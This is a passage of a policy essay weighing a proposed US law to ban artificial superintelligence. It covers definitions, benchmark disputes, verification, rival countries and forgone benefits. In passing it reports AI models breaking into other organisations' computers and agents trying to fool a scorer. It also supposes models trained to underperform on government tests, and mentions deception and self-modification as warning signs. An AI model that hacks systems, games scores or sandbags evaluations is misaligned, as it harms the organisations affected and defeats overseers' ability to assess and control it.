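Sanders and Casar accept the main premise of the impracticality argument, that nobody can predict what such systems will do, but draw the opposite conclusion. Sanders told reporters it was "fairly insane" that the technology industry doesn't know where AI may go next. Their reasoning has four steps:

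1. Nobody can foresee what a superintelligence would do, or be sure of controlling it.
2. Some of the possible results are irreversible.
3. None of them can happen unless somebody builds a superintelligence.
4. Therefore the law should forbid building one.

If this works, legislators don't need to know which scenario would happen or write a separate law for each. Suppose 40 of the 50 scenarios in the earlier example begin with a superintelligence. Their combined expected loss is $400 billion, so a ban with a 25% chance of preventing all 40 would save $100 billion on average.

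If people can't foresee the harm a superintelligence might do, as the first step holds, they can't foresee the benefits either, and those might include cures for most cancers. The sponsors therefore need the second step to explain why the possible losses should count for more. A later Congress could repeal a ban it regretted, even one called permanent, but it could do nothing about a system that had already escaped human control.

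The sponsors also cite the 2026 incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' computers. These incidents are good evidence that developers can lose control of systems they are testing, but weaker evidence that nobody could ever control a stronger one, since OpenAI deactivated its prototype once staff knew what it had done.

Sanders distrusts both the technology and the people in charge of it. *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet Інше ТВ, describes an October column for The Atlantic in which he accused Silicon Valley's richest men of being ready to let machines replace humanity. He quoted OpenAI head Sam Altman as writing in 2017 that humans would be the first species to design its own descendants. Remarks like Altman's help explain why Sanders won't rely on voluntary promises, but they don't show whether a ban would work.

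### Which humans, and which domains?

To enforce the ban, officials would have to decide what it means to exceed human performance "across most domains".

| The model competes against | Domains in which it does better | Does it exceed humans in most domains? |
|---|---|---|
| An average adult | 18 of 20 | Yes |
| A professional at the 90th percentile | 11 of 20 | Yes, barely |
| The best living expert | 6 of 20 | No |

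The list of domains matters as much as the choice of people. If officials dropped two of the 11 domains in which the model beat the professional, it would win in only half of the remaining 18 and would be legal.

The sponsors' wording doesn't require a system to be far better than the best humans, so the ban would also cover some systems that most researchers would call AGI.

The other definition, based on the ability to destroy or disempower humanity, is even harder to apply. Nobody can test for this ability by letting a model try. It also depends on outside conditions, since a model that could shut down every electricity grid today might be unable to in five years if power companies improve their security. To win a case, a prosecutor would have to show how a catastrophe that never happened could have happened, and the ban is supposed to make that kind of prediction unnecessary.

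### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

The sponsors announced their bill on 3 September, the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Axios reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's early summary of their bill, used a wider definition than the version they introduced three weeks later. It covered any system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to reach that level. If Brockman was right, OpenAI had just released the kind of product that the sponsors wanted to make punishable by prison. But under the later wording, a system that only equals humans would be legal unless it had one of the precursor characteristics or could disempower humanity.

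The evidence about Astra was also disputed. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a test in which the player must work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation gave Astra two scores on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a different harness, which used features OpenAI designed to manage the information the model works from. OpenAI said Astra "saturates" the test, but the foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

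OpenAI's claim and the foundation's caution are compatible, because a model can master one kind of puzzle without matching humans at most other things. But a court would need a single answer. If the legal limit were 95% on this test, Astra would be legal with the standard harness and illegal with the other. If the limit applied only to the model, a company could sell a legal model and let customers add software that made it superhuman. The early summary's phrase about easy modification would prevent this, but it could also make a developer responsible for software that did not exist when it trained the model.

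A ban would also change what companies want the tests to show. Developers today have good commercial reasons to describe their models as close to AGI. If that description could lead to a prison sentence, they would want low scores and might train their models to do badly on the government's tests, so officials would need tests that are hard to fail on purpose.

### Recognising a banned system before anyone builds it

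A test of a finished model comes too late to prevent that model from being built. Under the bill, officials would first see a plan. It could include the amount of computing power the developer intended to use, but that is an unreliable guide to what a model will be able to do. Comparing the plan with earlier models might not help much either. When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5%. By September it had reached 62.7%, which an official reviewing a plan in March would have had little reason to expect.

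Nuclear weapons, which the sponsors compare to superintelligence, are easier to recognise in advance. An inspector can measure how enriched uranium is, and physicists know roughly what level a bomb needs, but nobody knows what the equivalent measurement would be for a superintelligence.

The precursor characteristics are the sponsors' best answer. The department could test a partly trained model and stop the work if it found one of the listed abilities. Officials would then have to predict only which abilities come before superintelligence, instead of everything a superintelligence might do. Researchers can collect evidence on that narrower question from existing models.

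However, two of the characteristics that Roll Call lists are very broad. Any chatbot that can write a convincing lie has some capacity to deceive humans, and an agent that edits its own settings has modified its functions. Read literally, the bill could ban many products already on sale. Congress could limit the deception criterion to deceiving the people who supervise the system, and the self-modification criterion to changes that remove safety restrictions or substantially increase the system's abilities.

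Even a good review would make mistakes. Suppose developers submit 200 plans, of which ten would produce a banned system. If officials correctly reject 90% of those ten and wrongly reject 10% of the other 190, they stop nine banned systems, miss one, and block 19 lawful ones. Supporters of the ban might accept losing 19 useful systems, but they would be much more troubled by the banned one that was missed, because a single uncontrollable system could cause a catastrophe.

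Criminal penalties would also require researchers to predict the results of their work. In criminal law, people are generally reckless if they knowingly disregard a substantial risk. An engineer who tried a new training method could go to prison for ignoring the risk that it would produce a superintelligence, although experts disagree about how large that risk is. The law would be fairer if it based prison sentences on clearer acts, such as hiding a training run or continuing after an order to stop.

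The Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025 puts testing first. According to Congress Docket, the bill's testing programme at the Department of Energy would help Congress evaluate the risks of superintelligence and would propose options for government oversight. Legislators would have better evidence for writing a definition, but if progress were fast, a system that the definition would ban might exist before they finished writing it.

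### McGinnis and the problem of rival countries

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, argued against bans long before anyone proposed this one. *Accelerating AI* (McGinnis, 2010) responded to Bill Joy, a computer scientist who wanted humanity to give up the technologies that could lead to strong AI. McGinnis thought no country would do this alone, because computing power brings military advantages. If the United States did, he argued, it would give hostile governments a greater incentive to develop the technology, "empowering the worst nations on earth".

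Whether this objection succeeds depends on three numbers. Let a be the chance of catastrophe if an American company builds a superintelligence first, b the chance if a rival country does, and q the chance that a rival builds one despite an American ban. Assume that without the ban an American company would certainly build it first. The ban then lowers the risk when

qb < a.

| Risk if an American company builds it (a) | Risk if a rival builds it (b) | The ban lowers the risk if q is below |
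|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 100% |
| 5% | 10% | 50% |
| 5% | 25% | 20% |

McGinnis believed that the United States would take much more care than its rivals, so b would be much larger than a, and that rivals would continue despite a ban, so q would be high. If nobody can control a superintelligence, a and b are nearly equal, and an American ban helps even if it only slightly reduces the chance that anyone builds one. The calculation omits the danger that a rival might control the system and use it to dominate other countries. It also omits the value of delay, since a rival that had been following American research might take years longer to finish.

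McGinnis didn't think the danger of uncontrollable machines was very great. Evolution gave animals a drive to put themselves first, and he saw no reason why AI should share it. A machine might be indifferent to human welfare, but he thought indifference was "much more easily cured" than malice, because programmers could make the machine take human values into account. The attack on Hugging Face supports his view of AI's motives, since METR and Redwood found that the agents were mainly trying to fool a scorer. But it counts against his confidence in programmers, because one of the world's best-funded AI companies still hadn't cured that indifference 16 years later.

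McGinnis wanted the government to fund research on "friendly" AI (AI that would not choose to harm humans) instead of imposing a ban. He admitted that officials couldn't specify what such a system would look like, so he proposed that panels of scientists choose the projects, as they do in medical research. A safe system with a head start might then help prevent dangerous ones. This approach avoids having to define superintelligence in law, but it depends on the safe project staying ahead of competitors that spend less on safety.

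### Could an international ban be verified?

Sanders agrees that avoiding the most dangerous AI would ultimately require cooperation with China. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report published by the Los Angeles Times, he compares the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev. Representative Ro Khanna has called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI wants an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between the two countries.

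McGinnis considered verification hopeless because strong AI would be harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. Building a nuclear bomb requires relatively few technologies, substantial infrastructure, and more money than most groups other than governments can afford. By contrast, many routes could lead to strong AI, "artificial intelligence research can be done in a garage", and colleges can pay for it.

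The second and third reasons are much weaker now than in 2010. Developers train the leading models on thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, at a cost of $100 million or more. Inspectors could count chips and look for large data centres, although they would find it harder to establish what the computers were doing. A treaty that limited the largest training runs would therefore be more practical than the agreement McGinnis imagined.

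Enforcement might not stay practical for as long as a permanent ban would require. If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, it will fall by a factor of about 33,000 in ten years. Work that now takes 10,000 chips nearly 12 days would then take a single chip about three and a half days. The trend may not last that long, but if it does, McGinnis's concern about AI development in a garage becomes a serious problem. A treaty would give governments time to learn how to control such systems or to find other ways of detecting them.

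After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States announced a continuing dialogue with China and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Neither limits AI development. Earlier that week, Trump had told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

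Other governments have also shown little interest in a new regulator. In early September all G20 members, including China, endorsed principles that advise against creating new regulatory bodies specifically for AI, according to Forkast. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that policymakers should not treat every emerging technology "as a first-of-a-kind policy problem". That is sensible advice for most inventions, but a machine that could design its own successor is more likely than most to pose a new kind of problem.

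### The benefits forgone

The longer a ban lasts, the longer people go without any benefits of superintelligence. Suppose a superintelligence that people could control would save a million lives a year, and that a ban delays it by 50 years. The delay would result in 50 million deaths that could have been prevented, equal to about 0.6% of the people now living. Counting only people now living, the ban would have to reduce the chance of human extinction by more than 0.6 percentage points to save more lives than were lost to the delay. If that chance is 5%, the median in the survey by Grace and colleagues, the ban would need to reduce it by about an eighth.

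A ban that worked worldwide could pass this demanding test, but an American ban that only let another country develop superintelligence first might not. McGinnis adds that a ban could also deprive governments of the warnings strong AI could give about the dangers of other new technologies, a role he compares to that of a fire alarm.

Casar emphasises that the bill would not pause all AI, and he is enthusiastic about AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs". A specialised model for reading scans would probably fall well below the threshold. But researchers also use the largest general-purpose models, and during the pause no one could train better ones.

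### Models already in use

Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ operations by June 2025, so the pause would affect many existing products. Companies could apparently keep offering models they had already released, but could not modify or fine-tune them, so a hospital that wanted to adapt one to its own records would have to wait.

The rule could also make some models more dangerous. If researchers found a way around a model's safeguards, as Amazon's did with Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, its developer might be unable to retrain it to fix the problem. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, but it wouldn't be fully operating during the pause. Congress could solve this by exempting repairs that only make a model safer, though officials would need to check that companies didn't disguise ordinary upgrades as repairs.

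Nobody can say how long the pause would last. The EU took about two years after passing its AI Act to start enforcing the rules for general-purpose models, and an American department starting from nothing might take just as long. Requiring the department to be "fully staffed" would also make it easy for politicians to manipulate the timing. A President could prolong the pause by leaving jobs empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and issuing weak rules. A fixed end date, which Congress could vote to extend, would be harder to abuse.

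### Laboratory employees and their bosses

Several people who build AI support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and he objects to taking that gamble. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely result of the current path. Their support shows that some people inside the laboratories are worried about superintelligence, but a few signatures are not enough to tell what most of their colleagues think.

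The heads of the laboratories have also talked about slowing down, but on different terms. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, collects several of their statements.

| Proposal | Condition | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter signed by Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and others, 2023 | None; governments should impose a pause if laboratories refuse | At least six months |
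| Demis Hassabis, January 2026 | Other countries and companies pause too | Not stated |
| Dario Amodei, February 2026 | Other countries slow down too | Not stated |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | None | Permanent ban; pause until the department is ready |

Hassabis and Amodei describe a situation in which each developer would slow down if the others did, but none wants to go first. A law solves the domestic part of this problem because it applies to every American company at once, but it can't satisfy Hassabis and Amodei's condition about other countries. Casar's reply to people who want an international agreement first is that no other industry regulates itself through voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument against relying on promises such as the White House accord, but it leaves open what China would do.

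Even some advocates of strict regulation have not backed the bill. Steinhauser, whose group supports the AI Kill Switch Act, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but that a "more measured approach" was necessary. In his Atlantic column, Sanders cited figures showing that 91% of Americans think AI needs safeguards and 73% fear it could threaten humanity's survival. Neither figure measures support for a permanent ban or a pause of unknown length.

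### The bill's prospects

The House sent the bill to its Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, and the Senate sent it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The bill was still in committee in November, and Congress is very unlikely to pass it before 3 January 2027, when it will otherwise lapse.

Supporters will probably try again. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and one of the original House sponsors, wants the pause and the ban at the top of her party's agenda from the first day of the new Congress. William Lawrence, a newly elected Michigan Democrat, has also called for a pause on AI development. The law firm Crowell & Moring's forecast, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), describes some bipartisan interest in banning superintelligence, but also divided government that makes the scope and timing of any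 law uncertain. Despite Democratic gains in the midterms, the sponsors would need many Republican votes to override a veto from a President who sees AI as a race.

Congress could pursue some of the bill's aims separately. Crowell & Moring expect Congress may restrict exports of AI chips before the new members take their seats, and Lau and colleagues describe a bipartisan push to do so in the year-end defence bill. Tighter controls could slow a Chinese project without stopping an American one. They would reduce q, the chance that a rival builds a superintelligence despite an American ban, but they might also make China less willing to negotiate a shared ban.
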